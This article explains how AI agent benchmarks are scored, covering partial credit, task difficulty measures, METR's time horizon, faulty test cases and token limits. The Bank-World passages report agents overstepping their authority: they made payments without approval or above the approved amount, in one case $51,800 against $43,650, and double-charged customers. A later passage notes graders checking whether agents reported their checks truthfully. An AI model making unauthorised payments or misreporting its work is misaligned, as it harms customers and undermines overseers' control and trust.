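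The record of completed steps is much more useful for finding faults than the percentage is. Chong and colleagues ran an agent 20 times on one airline case, and its progress was 60% in 10 runs and 40% in 7. This pattern suggested that the agent was consistently missing the same step or steps, but they had to read the trajectories to learn that it had failed to cancel an old reservation.

A completion percentage can hide which requirements an agent fails. In a Bank-World task about the sale of a truck, the agent had to divide the money correctly and describe the status of the truck's title truthfully. Opus divided the money correctly in all eight runs but got the title status right in only four. Sol got the title status right in all eight runs but divided the money correctly in only two. If those were the only two requirements, Opus would score 75% and Sol 62.5%. These scores would not show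 that Opus needs to improve at reporting the title status and Sol at dividing the money.

A table of steps can also reveal a pattern across many tasks. In 574 of the 800 single-turn runs, the agent's main decision was acceptable, but in 173 of those it failed to complete the actions that the decision required. A developer could not have learned this from the mean reward or the number of full passes.

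Scoring 20 steps gives 20 results, but they aren't independent. When they mostly pass or fail together, they carry little more information than one result. Feng and colleagues reviewed 69 failures in which a model's changes stopped the software from building or running properly. In 65 of them, the finished software met none of the requirements. A model may have written sound code for most of the features and lost all credit because of one mistake in a shared file.

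Mandatory requirements further reduce the extra information that partial credit provides. In the multi-turn part of Bank-World, only three of Sol's 200 runs earned a partial reward, so its mean reward adds almost no information to its count of full passes. The benefit of partial credit therefore depends on how often agents finish some steps and miss others for unrelated reasons. A test designer can check this by counting the runs that score strictly between zero and full marks.

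### When half the work is worth nothing

A completion percentage counts half the steps as half the value, which is wrong for many tasks, including the flight booking. Completing a step can even leave the customer worse off than if the agent had done nothing, for example if it charges the card but fails to secure a seat.

Bank-World has several examples of this kind. In a task about returned payments, all four models charged a customer twice for the same fees, first by subtracting them from the credits they posted and then by charging them separately. In 23 runs this left the customer $344.20 short. In another task the agent had to divide $40,000 among three business partners, and in 15 runs it paid out exactly $40,000 in the wrong proportions, giving one partner $165 too much at the others' expense. A step that checked only the total would have passed all 15 runs.

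Software has the same problem. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a password manager that has every feature the user asked for, and so is 100% complete by that count, but displays the saved passwords in plain text.

Steps are rarely equal in value or difficulty, and an agent may earn most of its credit from the easy ones. In MemoryArena's shopping cases, the agent makes six purchases that must be compatible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a progress score of 79%, an average of 4.7 correct purchases out of six, but it got all six right in only 12% of cases. He and colleagues also found that agents did worse on later subtasks than on earlier ones in every part of the test, so much of the progress score comes from early in each case, when the agent has little to remember.

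Some measures also give extra credit for early progress. Chong and colleagues plot the share of completed steps against the number of conversational turns and calculate the area under the curve. On one reminder task, Mistral Nemo and GPT-5 reached the same final progress, but the area was 0.88 for Mistral and 0.61 for GPT-5. Mistral had called its tools immediately and asked the user for clarification afterwards, while GPT-5 had asked first. Mistral's approach is fine for looking up a reminder, but most customers would prefer an agent that asks before moving money, and that agent would score lower on this measure.

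In principle, an agent might earn credit for doing nothing. Rupawalla calculated what an idle agent could score on 50 banking tasks. On 45 of them, the mandatory requirements forced the reward to zero. On the other five, the highest possible reward was between 0.67 and 0.90. Those limits assume that the model judge would pass everything it could, so actual scores would probably be much lower. A designer can find the actual scores by running an idle agent through the complete grader.

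### Weights, mandatory steps and two figures

Weights are the simplest reply to the objection that steps differ in value. If step j has weight wⱼ, and xⱼ is 1 for a completed step and 0 for a missed one, the completion percentage becomes

(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

In the flight task, giving the payment seven points and the other three steps one point each would lower the score of the run with the failed payment from 50% to 20%. That looks more sensible, but another designer might give the payment four points, which would make the score 29%. Xu and colleagues had someone who had not created the tasks check that the points were consistent. This helps, but it can't make the weights objective. Positive weights also can't show that a completed step did harm.

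Mandatory steps deal with harm more directly. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) arranges the criteria for each of its 300 web tasks in a dependency graph, and a criterion fails automatically if it depends on one that has failed. Under this rule, an airline's agent would get no credit for emailing confirmation of a booking it never paid for. The paper's main figure is the success rate, which counts a task as successful only if every criterion passes. It separately reports the share of criteria passed.

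Requiring an agent to meet every criterion can be too strict when a task has dozens of them, some trivial. The 60 software tasks of Heiner and colleagues have 1,287 criteria, and an expert has graded nearly all of these by severity. An agent passes a task if it meets every criterion in the two most severe classes, however many of the others it misses. These two classes contain 374 criteria across the 60 tasks, and more than half of them concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent reported its checks truthfully. The benchmark also calculates a weighted score with partial credit, but the public leaderboard shows only the pass rate. Heiner and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that a single confident but unsupported claim makes a reviewer doubt the rest of the work.

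It is still hard to tell from the score how bad a failure was. In 41 multi-turn runs on Bank-World, an agent made a payment without approval or for an amount other than the one approved. In one of them, Gemini transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650. All 41 runs scored zero, as an idle agent would on most of the tasks. A bank would want a separate count of unauthorised payments.

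The remaining reply is to report the full success rate and the case average side by side. When success means completing every step, the two figures together also give the average completion of the failed attempts:

(case average − full success rate) / (1 − full success rate)

For the invented agent, the average completion of failed attempts is (73.75 − 58.33) / 41.67, or 37%, which matches the five in the table (60, 50, 25, 10 and 40%). For the best agent tested by Xu and colleagues, with 48.3% of points and 30.3% full success, it is about 26%. That agent was usually far from finishing when it failed, which the headline score of 39.3% doesn't show.

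Average progress and success rate should be compared only when they come from the same attempts. Yu and colleagues report GPT-5's results by the number of checkpoints in a support ticket. A ticket with one checkpoint can't be partly completed, so average progress on these tickets should equal the success rate. Average progress was 58.5%, but the success rate was 45.8% for a single attempt and 58.5% for at least one success in two attempts. The progress figure therefore seems to come from the better of two attempts. On tickets with four checkpoints, average progress was 32.9%, which is 23.7 points above the single-attempt success rate but only 13.7 points above the two-attempt rate. Comparing progress with the single-attempt rate would therefore greatly overstate how much the agent completed on tickets it didn't finish.

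## How difficulty is measured and what the hardest test cases do to a score

The invented agent missed 51 steps over its three runs, 45 of them in case D. How to interpret its scores therefore depends mostly on why it fails D. The work may be too hard for the agent, a fault in the case may make it impossible to pass, or the agent may run out of time. To tell which, a tester needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from this agent's results.

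### Four measures of difficulty

The simplest measure of difficulty is the number of steps a case requires, and on some tests it predicts failure. On CirrusBench's technical support tickets, GPT-5 succeeded in a single attempt on 45.8% of tickets with one checkpoint and 9.2% of those with four. However, the count depends on how finely the designer divides the work, and it gives easy and hard steps equal weight. Copying 40 addresses between spreadsheets takes 40 easy steps, while finding the faulty line in a large program might count as one step that most agents fail.

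Difficulty can also be measured by how long a skilled person needs to complete the task. The best-known test that does this comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt the same tasks as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. (The geometric mean of 2 and 8 hours is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4 hours.) METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't count a job as long if it is made up of many short ones, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

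Human completion times are expensive to collect and not very precise. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR estimated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where too few people finish a task, an expert guesses its length, and 80% of those guesses fall within a factor of four. A task with a guessed length of 6 hours probably takes between 1.5 and 24 hours.

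Measuring a case's difficulty by the share of agents that fail it requires no human volunteers and shows directly how hard the case is for agents. However, the result depends on which agents took the test. A case that nine in ten agents failed in January may be easy for the models available in December.

A latent difficulty corrects for this by estimating the difficulty of the cases and the ability of the agents together. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for school tests. It gives each agent an ability a and each case a difficulty d, and the chance that the agent passes the case is

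p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

so only the difference between the two numbers matters. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Here are two agents and two cases.

| | Case X (d = 0) | Case Y (d = 2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weaker agent (a = 0) | 50% | 12% |
| Stronger agent (a = 2) | 88% | 50% |

Suppose a tester gives test case X only to the weaker of two agents and test case Y only to the stronger one. If each agent fails its case 50% of the time, the cases look equally hard. Fitting a Rasch model can show that Y is harder, as long as the two agents have also attempted some of the same cases, because the results on those shared cases show how far apart the agents' abilities are.

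The model works poorly on cases that the agent always or never finishes, as the invented data show. The agent finished B in two of three runs, which is odds of 2 to 1, so if its ability is set at 0, the best estimate of B's difficulty is −ln 2, or −0.69. C gets the same value, although it has three more steps. But A and D have no finite estimate. The agent never finished D, so the fit keeps improving as D's difficulty rises. It always finished A, so the fit keeps improving as A's difficulty falls.

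### Where the measures disagree

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared human time with latent difficulty. They fitted an extended Rasch model to METR's results for 26 language models on 228 software tasks. The extended model starts with the difficulty predicted from a task's human time, then adjusts it according to how the language models did on that task and similar ones. This also keeps the difficulty estimates finite for tasks that every language model failed.

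Difficulty rose with the time humans take to complete a task, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that improves from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks has therefore advanced much less than one that improves from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line on all 12 measures they tried, and most of the improvement came from models whose ability fell in or near the 2-to-30-minute range.

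Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. METR tested a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is about the limit of what that agent can do. It always solved around a third of them and always failed around a third. Outside software, human time can be an even worse guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR work that found little correlation between human time and success on questions about videos, and a study that found the same for ordinary workplace tasks.

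One problem with latent difficulty is that it gives each case a single number for all agents. Under the Rasch model, the abler of two agents has the better chance on every case. But in Bank-World's truck sale, Opus was better than Sol at dividing the money and worse at describing the title. If those two requirements were separate cases, no choice of abilities and difficulties could reproduce that result.

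None of the four measures can replace the others, but large disagreements between them help identify tasks to check, such as one that a person can do in ten minutes but every agent fails.

### Removing case D

D is the hardest of the four invented cases, with the most steps and the highest failure rate. Removing it changes the scores over all three runs as follows.

| Score | With D | Without D | Rise in points | D's weight |
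|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Case average | 73.75% | 90.0% | 16 | 1/4 |
| Pooled step rate | 54.1% | 88.2% | 34 | 20/37 |
| Full success rate | 58.3% | 77.8% | 19 | 1/4 |

The agent's behaviour is the same in both columns. If w is the weight of a case in the score, S the score with the case included, and p the score on the case itself, then removing it raises the score by

w / (1 − w) × (S − p)

The case average rises by 1/3 × (73.75 − 25), or 16.25 points. The pooled step rate starts lower but rises by 34 points, because D's greater weight makes the multiplier 20/17. In the full success rate, D has the same weight as in the case average but scores 0 instead of 25%. This widens the gap between D's score and the overall score, so the rise is 19 points.

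One hard case matters much less in a long test, where the effect depends mainly on the proportion of hard cases. With 100 cases and the same case average, dropping one case like D would add only half a point. If 20 of the 100 were like D, dropping all 20 would add 12 points. The pooled step rate is an exception, because one case with hundreds of steps can dominate it however many other cases there are.

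Whether 90% or 73.75% describes the agent better depends on the work it will do. A company with no jobs like D can reasonably ignore D, but it should decide this before it sees the results, because dropping the worst case raises any agent's score. Reporting scores separately for easy, medium and hard cases avoids the problem if the test has enough cases in each group.

### Cases that every agent fails

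Suppose one agent passes eight of ten cases and another passes four, so their full success rates are 80% and 40%. If the tester adds two cases that both agents fail, the rates drop to 67% and 33%. Each score falls by a sixth, so the first is still twice the second, but the gap between them narrows from 40 points to 33. The new cases don't help show which agent is better, because both agents fail them.

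A completion percentage may still distinguish between agents on such a case. For example, a second agent might match the invented one on A, B and C, but complete 15, 13 and 11 of D's steps in its three runs. Both agents would have a full success rate of 58.3%, but the second would have a case average of 83.75%, against 73.75% for the first. The whole difference comes from D, which neither agent finished in any run.

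Under the Rasch model, the information a pass-or-fail case gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of passing. This product is 0.25 when the chance is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%, and it falls symmetrically towards 0%. An ideal test for comparing two agents would therefore consist mostly of cases that each agent passes about half the time.

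A few cases that every agent fails are still worth keeping. They show that the test has room for better agents, and they become informative as agents improve. A test without them can't put an upper limit on what the best agent can do. METR's time horizon had this problem.

### METR's time horizon

A time horizon expresses an agent's ability as a length of human work. The 50% time horizon is the human time of a task that the agent has an even chance of completing. METR finds it by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. If t is the human time and h the horizon, the chance of success is

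p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β sets how steeply the curve falls. For an agent with a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1, the chance is 80% on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a sixteen-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 1 hour.

This closely resembles the Rasch model, with human time in place of a fitted difficulty. The hours measure how long a task takes a skilled newcomer. The agent usually works several times faster. METR compares its contractors to a new employee or freelancer with no background in the project, who needs longer than somebody who already knows the code.

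Version 1.1 of the test, from January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent attempts each one several times, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person 8 hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just 5 of those. No task is longer than 30 hours.

The test had too few long tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. The model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks, the guesswork in estimating how long they take humans, and the fact that the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement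 is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The interval is so wide because the curve is shallow. METR estimates Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at roughly 1 hour 10 minutes and its 50% horizon at 12 hours, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that slope, the model would still pass 37% of 30-hour tasks, so even the longest tasks in the test don't show where it stops succeeding. A shallow curve also turns small errors in the success rate into large errors in the horizon. If the true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, with the same slope, the horizon would be nearly 24 hours. Each of the 31 long tasks accounts for about 3 percentage points of that group's success rate, so different results on three or four of them could have made that much difference.

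More runs of the same tasks would help very little. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and the fitted curves were right. An agent that passes a task once will usually pass it again, so an eighth run adds much less than a new task would.

METR's intervals take this into account by redrawing the task families (groups of similar tasks), tasks and runs at random, refitting the curve, and repeating the process many times to see how far the horizon moves. The intervals therefore mostly reflect which tasks happen to be in the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the older version of the test had only six tasks between 2 and 4 hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could have raised a model's horizon by training it on such contests.

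Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, METR raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. It measured some of the same models on both versions, so comparing their results shows directly how much the tasks affect a model's score.

| Model | Horizon in version 1.0, minutes | Horizon in version 1.1, minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
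| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |

Adding more long tasks made the estimate for Opus 4.5 less uncertain, lowering its upper limit from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and to chance in the runs, and a smaller part to new software for running the tests. The change also made progress look faster, as the horizon's doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

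### How much the statistics matter

In its March 2026 note, METR tested how the horizon for Opus 4.6, then 11 hours 59 minutes, would change under other reasonable choices.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has not published | 7 h 11 min |
| Correct for errors in human times | About 7 h 38 min, very uncertain |
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower |
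| Pretend the model passed every task under 15 minutes | About 9 h |

In the last row, better performance produces a lower 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there count heavily against the fit. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve is steeper, the 50% horizon falls by a quarter, and the 80% horizon almost doubles to more than 2 hours. A strong model's 50% horizon therefore depends partly on how it does on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

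Five research tasks account for nearly 5 hours of the horizon and almost all of the effect of leaving out the published tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these five. The model may simply be very good at that kind of work.

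Most of the changes in the note lower the horizon, but other corrections raise it. METR leaves out the times of people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for those failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis.

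The horizon is therefore more reliable for comparing models than for judging whether a model can do a 12-hour job. Nguyen and Fithian reached the same conclusion using their extended Rasch model. When they rescaled the model's ability estimates, these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match).

### The newest estimates

By May 2026 the test could no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A month later METR gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model can do. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find that limit.

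METR has since added tasks to its test, including some that would take people far longer than the original ones and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage is doubling every 3.6 months.

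According to the update's full title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and longer tasks solve only part of the problem. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. An agent's failure on such a task is hard to place on a scale of hours, because the agent may lack judgement rather than stamina. A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian had also warned that difficulty may not keep rising with human time beyond 30 hours as it does below that point. It could flatten again or rise steeply.

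### Cases that reject correct work

Faults in the test matter more as agents get better. METR explained in January 2026 that it doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of human completion time, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

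Real tests can have many more faulty cases than that. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from open-source Python projects, each with a short description. The agent has to fix the bug, and its fix counts only if it passes tests the agent can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty cases from a larger collection.

Two years later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the cases that remained hard. The company took 138 that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

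- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and insisted on details the description never mentioned
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide and checked for features the description didn't ask for
- 5.1% had other faults

In one of the narrow cases, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests load a function called get_annotation because the original programmer wrote one with that name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests start. In one of the wide cases, the original programmer fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The tests check all three fixes, although the task description covers only one.

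Checking that each case is solvable would not reveal either fault, because the original repair passes its own tests. Failure rates and latent difficulties would not reveal them either. Both measures would rank these cases among the hardest in the test, although nothing about the work explains that difficulty.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the cases in the audit, which OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them. It comes to 82 cases, or 16.4% of the whole test. If all 82 were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so at most 2.7 points of improvement would have remained.

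GPT-5.2 solved 31 cases that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for such memorization, and each could reproduce parts of some original repairs or descriptions. Cases that no agent could solve would affect all scores equally, but these faulty cases may rank agents by how much of the answer was in their training data. Thirty-one cases are worth 6.2 points on this test, slightly more than that entire six-month rise.

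OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Another option is to repair or remove the faulty cases, but that would address only tests that reject correct work. The audit left out the cases that o3 passed consistently, so it had little chance of finding tests that accept wrong work. Gan and colleagues' review of failed web runs had the same limitation.

### Limits on tokens and time

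A case can also look hard because the tester stopped the agent too early. Most tests limit the tokens, time or actions in a run, and a limit that is generous for a short case may be far too low for a long one.

Suppose the invented agent needs 50,000 tokens for each step and the limit is 400,000. Test cases A, B and C fit within the limit, though C only just does. On D the agent can complete at most 8 of the 20 steps, so its completion percentage can't exceed 40%, however capable it is. It reached 40% in run 3 and might have finished with a higher limit. In runs 1 and 2 it completed only five and two steps, so the limit is a less likely explanation for those scores, unless the agent used up its tokens on failed attempts.

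*More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a person takes on the same task. It covers 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, and for each task it uses the successful run with the fewest tokens by any agent. The number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. If a limit of 1 million tokens is just enough for a one-hour task, a ten-hour task will therefore need about 5 to 10 million.

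AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These imply a much steeper rise than the fitted powers do, so the relation between task length and tokens is only good for rough planning. The relation also leaves out every task that no agent has solved, and those may need the most tokens. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

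A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. These cutoffs are hard to notice because people already expect failures on tasks that have many steps and take humans a long time. They can also distort a time horizon, since the measured success rate drops at the point where the tokens run out. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens before publishing a result.

Other testers can do the same by recording why each run ended. If the agent stopped by itself, a higher limit would probably not have helped. If the limit stopped it, the tester can run the case again with twice the limit and see whether the score goes up. Some limits do belong in the test. If a customer needs a ticket within ten minutes, the score should count a booking that takes an hour as a failure.

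## From the success rate of a step to the success rate of a task

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will finish only about a third of 20-step jobs if a single mistake ruins the job. This calculation depends on assumptions that real agents often violate. Some of these assumptions make the estimate too low, and others make it too high.

### The pⁿ formula

Let p now stand for the chance that the agent completes one step. Assume that p is the same for every step, that the steps are independent, and that the agent can't repair a mistake. The chance of completing the first two steps is p × p, and the chance of completing all n is

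P(full success) = pⁿ

Setting pⁿ equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives the number of steps at which success falls to s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| p | Full success on 20 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Average completion of a 20-step case |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 12% | 7 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 14 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 693 | 99% |

The last column assumes that a run ends at its first failed step. An agent with p = 0.95 therefore completes 61% of a case's steps on average but finishes the whole case only 36% of the time.

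Sinha and colleagues use the second formula to argue that tests of single steps can make progress look slower than it is. Raising the success rate of a step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on such a test, but it makes the longest manageable task about ten times as long.

The pooled step rate is too low to use as p in the formula, because it counts steps that the agent never reached as failures. The invented agent's pooled rate is 54.1%, which would predict a 9% success rate on case A, but the agent finished that case every time. We can estimate p by assuming that the agent works through the steps in order and that each unfinished run stopped at the first failure. Under these assumptions, the agent attempted 65 steps over its three runs, completed 60 and failed 5, so p is 60/65, or 92.3%.

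| Case | Steps | Predicted full success | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4 | 73% | 3 of 3 |
| B | 5 | 67% | 2 of 3 |
| C | 8 | 53% | 2 of 3 |
| D | 20 | 20% | 0 of 3 |

The predictions add up to 6.4 successes in 12 attempts, close to the agent's actual 7. But the five failures are spread unevenly. Three came in the 18 steps the agent attempted in D, and two in the 47 steps it attempted elsewhere. Five failures are too few to tell whether D's steps are harder, but if they are, no single value of p fits all the agent's steps.

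### Does the failure rate stay the same?

The hazard is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. The pⁿ formula assumes that it is 1 − p at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption on seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using their task of keeping a running total of the numbers assigned to words. The models received one word per turn and answered without reasoning first.

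All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, although every turn involved the same kind of small sum.

This drop in accuracy could come from the growing length of the conversation, or from models being more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. To separate the two, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with a set in which a chosen share was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length explains part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they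 call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but inserted errors still lowered their accuracy.

When one mistake is enough to fail a task, self-conditioning doesn't affect the rate of full success, because it starts only after the first error, when the run has already failed. Full success depends only on the error rate at each step in runs with no earlier errors. Self-conditioning does lower the average accuracy of later steps, because the averages include steps from runs that had already gone wrong. Multiplying those averages together therefore underestimates full success. Self-conditioning does more harm where the agent could have recovered from a mistake, or where the score gives partial credit.

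Models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. With reasoning on, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the history also helped a model that didn't reason, but this only suits tasks in which the agent doesn't need those turns.

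The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct on such tasks is subjective.

The scores for individual models date from September 2025 and are now out of date. GPT-5 could add up a list of 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. Under the pⁿ formula, GPT-5's figure implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

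### A task of 196 dependent calls

A year later, Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested a longer chain with tools. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b use MD5, a standard procedure, to turn a message into a 32-character code called a digest. The computation takes 196 tool calls. The tools do the arithmetic, but the model has to copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next, and a single error makes the digest wrong. At p = 0.99, the formula predicts a 14% success rate.

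On one hosting service, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a digest got it right, or 62%. That would require a per-step success rate p of 99.75%. But another 71 runs on the service produced no digest, some because the researchers had aborted them during development. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the task success rate to 20% and p to 99.2%.

The hazard was not constant. Nearly half of the 71 runs, or about a third of all 105, stopped within the first 24 calls. Under a constant hazard that left 20% of runs successful at the end, only 18% would have stopped by then.

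Much of the trouble seems to come from how the hosting services handled the model's reasoning. The model could keep track of the numbers through all 196 calls when the service passed back its reasoning from earlier turns. Without that reasoning, it usually looped or gave up within 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same text into the model's visible messages did not help. The runs therefore probably mix two set-ups, one with a high hazard in the early calls and one with a low hazard throughout.

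Some errors also recurred in the same place. MD5 has 64 rounds, and seven of the longer runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47. None of the successful runs did this. Independent errors with a constant probability would not fall in the same rounds so often, and a developer who found such a pattern could look for its cause instead of treating it as bad luck.

### Mistakes that the agent repairs

Pai and Xian also ran a version in which a second copy of the model did the arithmetic, answering each question three times and returning the majority answer. This copy typically erred by subtracting the wrong multiple of 2³² from a sum. It often corrected the error while reasoning, and the majority vote removed most of the remaining errors.

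If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do any harm, the effective success rate of a step becomes

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, the success rate per step after repairs is 0.99, so full success on 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. An agent that checks its work can therefore succeed far more often than we would expect from its raw error rate. But the formula only counts successful repairs, and some mistakes are hard to notice. In the MD5 runs, once the model had copied a number wrongly, every later tool call used the wrong number and returned a normal-looking result. Most of the failed runs failed because of a copying error like this or a missing or repeated call.

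### Mixing easy and hard cases

Even if every step within a case has the same success rate, p, that rate may differ between cases. If a test has 100 easy cases where p is 0.99 and 100 hard ones where p is 0.90, each with 20 steps, the agent finishes 82% of the easy cases and 12% of the hard ones, or 47% overall. Using the average p of 0.945 for every case would give only 0.945²⁰, or 32%.

The average of pⁿ over a set of cases is never lower than the nth power of the average p, so raising an average step rate to the nth power can only make the prediction too low. The same error occurs when a tester uses an average success rate to predict pass^k, which measures how often all k runs of a case succeed.

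Mixing cases also distorts the hazard. The table follows the same 200 cases, with the tasks extended to 50 steps for the last row.

| Next step | Easy cases still going | Hard cases still going | Hazard over all cases |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 91 | 39 | 3.7% |
| 20 | 83 | 14 | 2.3% |
| 50 | 61 | 1 | 1.1% |

The agent's hazard stays constant within each case. The agent appears to become more reliable as it works because the hard cases drop out early, leaving mostly easy ones in the later rows. A tester who fitted a curve to the last column might wrongly conclude that the agent was good at recovering from mistakes, and could not detect the error from the totals.

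The error can go the other way when longer cases also have harder steps, as may be true of case D. Success then falls faster with length than we would predict from a p estimated on short cases.

### Ord's half-life

Most published data on long tasks, including the results behind METR's time horizon, don't record individual steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea behind the pⁿ formula to METR's results by replacing steps with minutes of human work. If the hazard is the same for every such minute, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

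S(t) = 0.5^(t / h)

where h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's, and doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success.

This predicts that the 80% horizon will be 32% of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered that close enough to 32% given the noise. The curve also fitted the data for several models about as well as METR's logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two.

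Ord also suggested that long tasks may consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent has to get right, and that the agents of the time may have been poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they actually succeeded on more than 20%. Ord cautioned that this might only reflect a mixture of people with different abilities, and added in a footnote that a mixture of tasks could have the same effect on the curves for agents.

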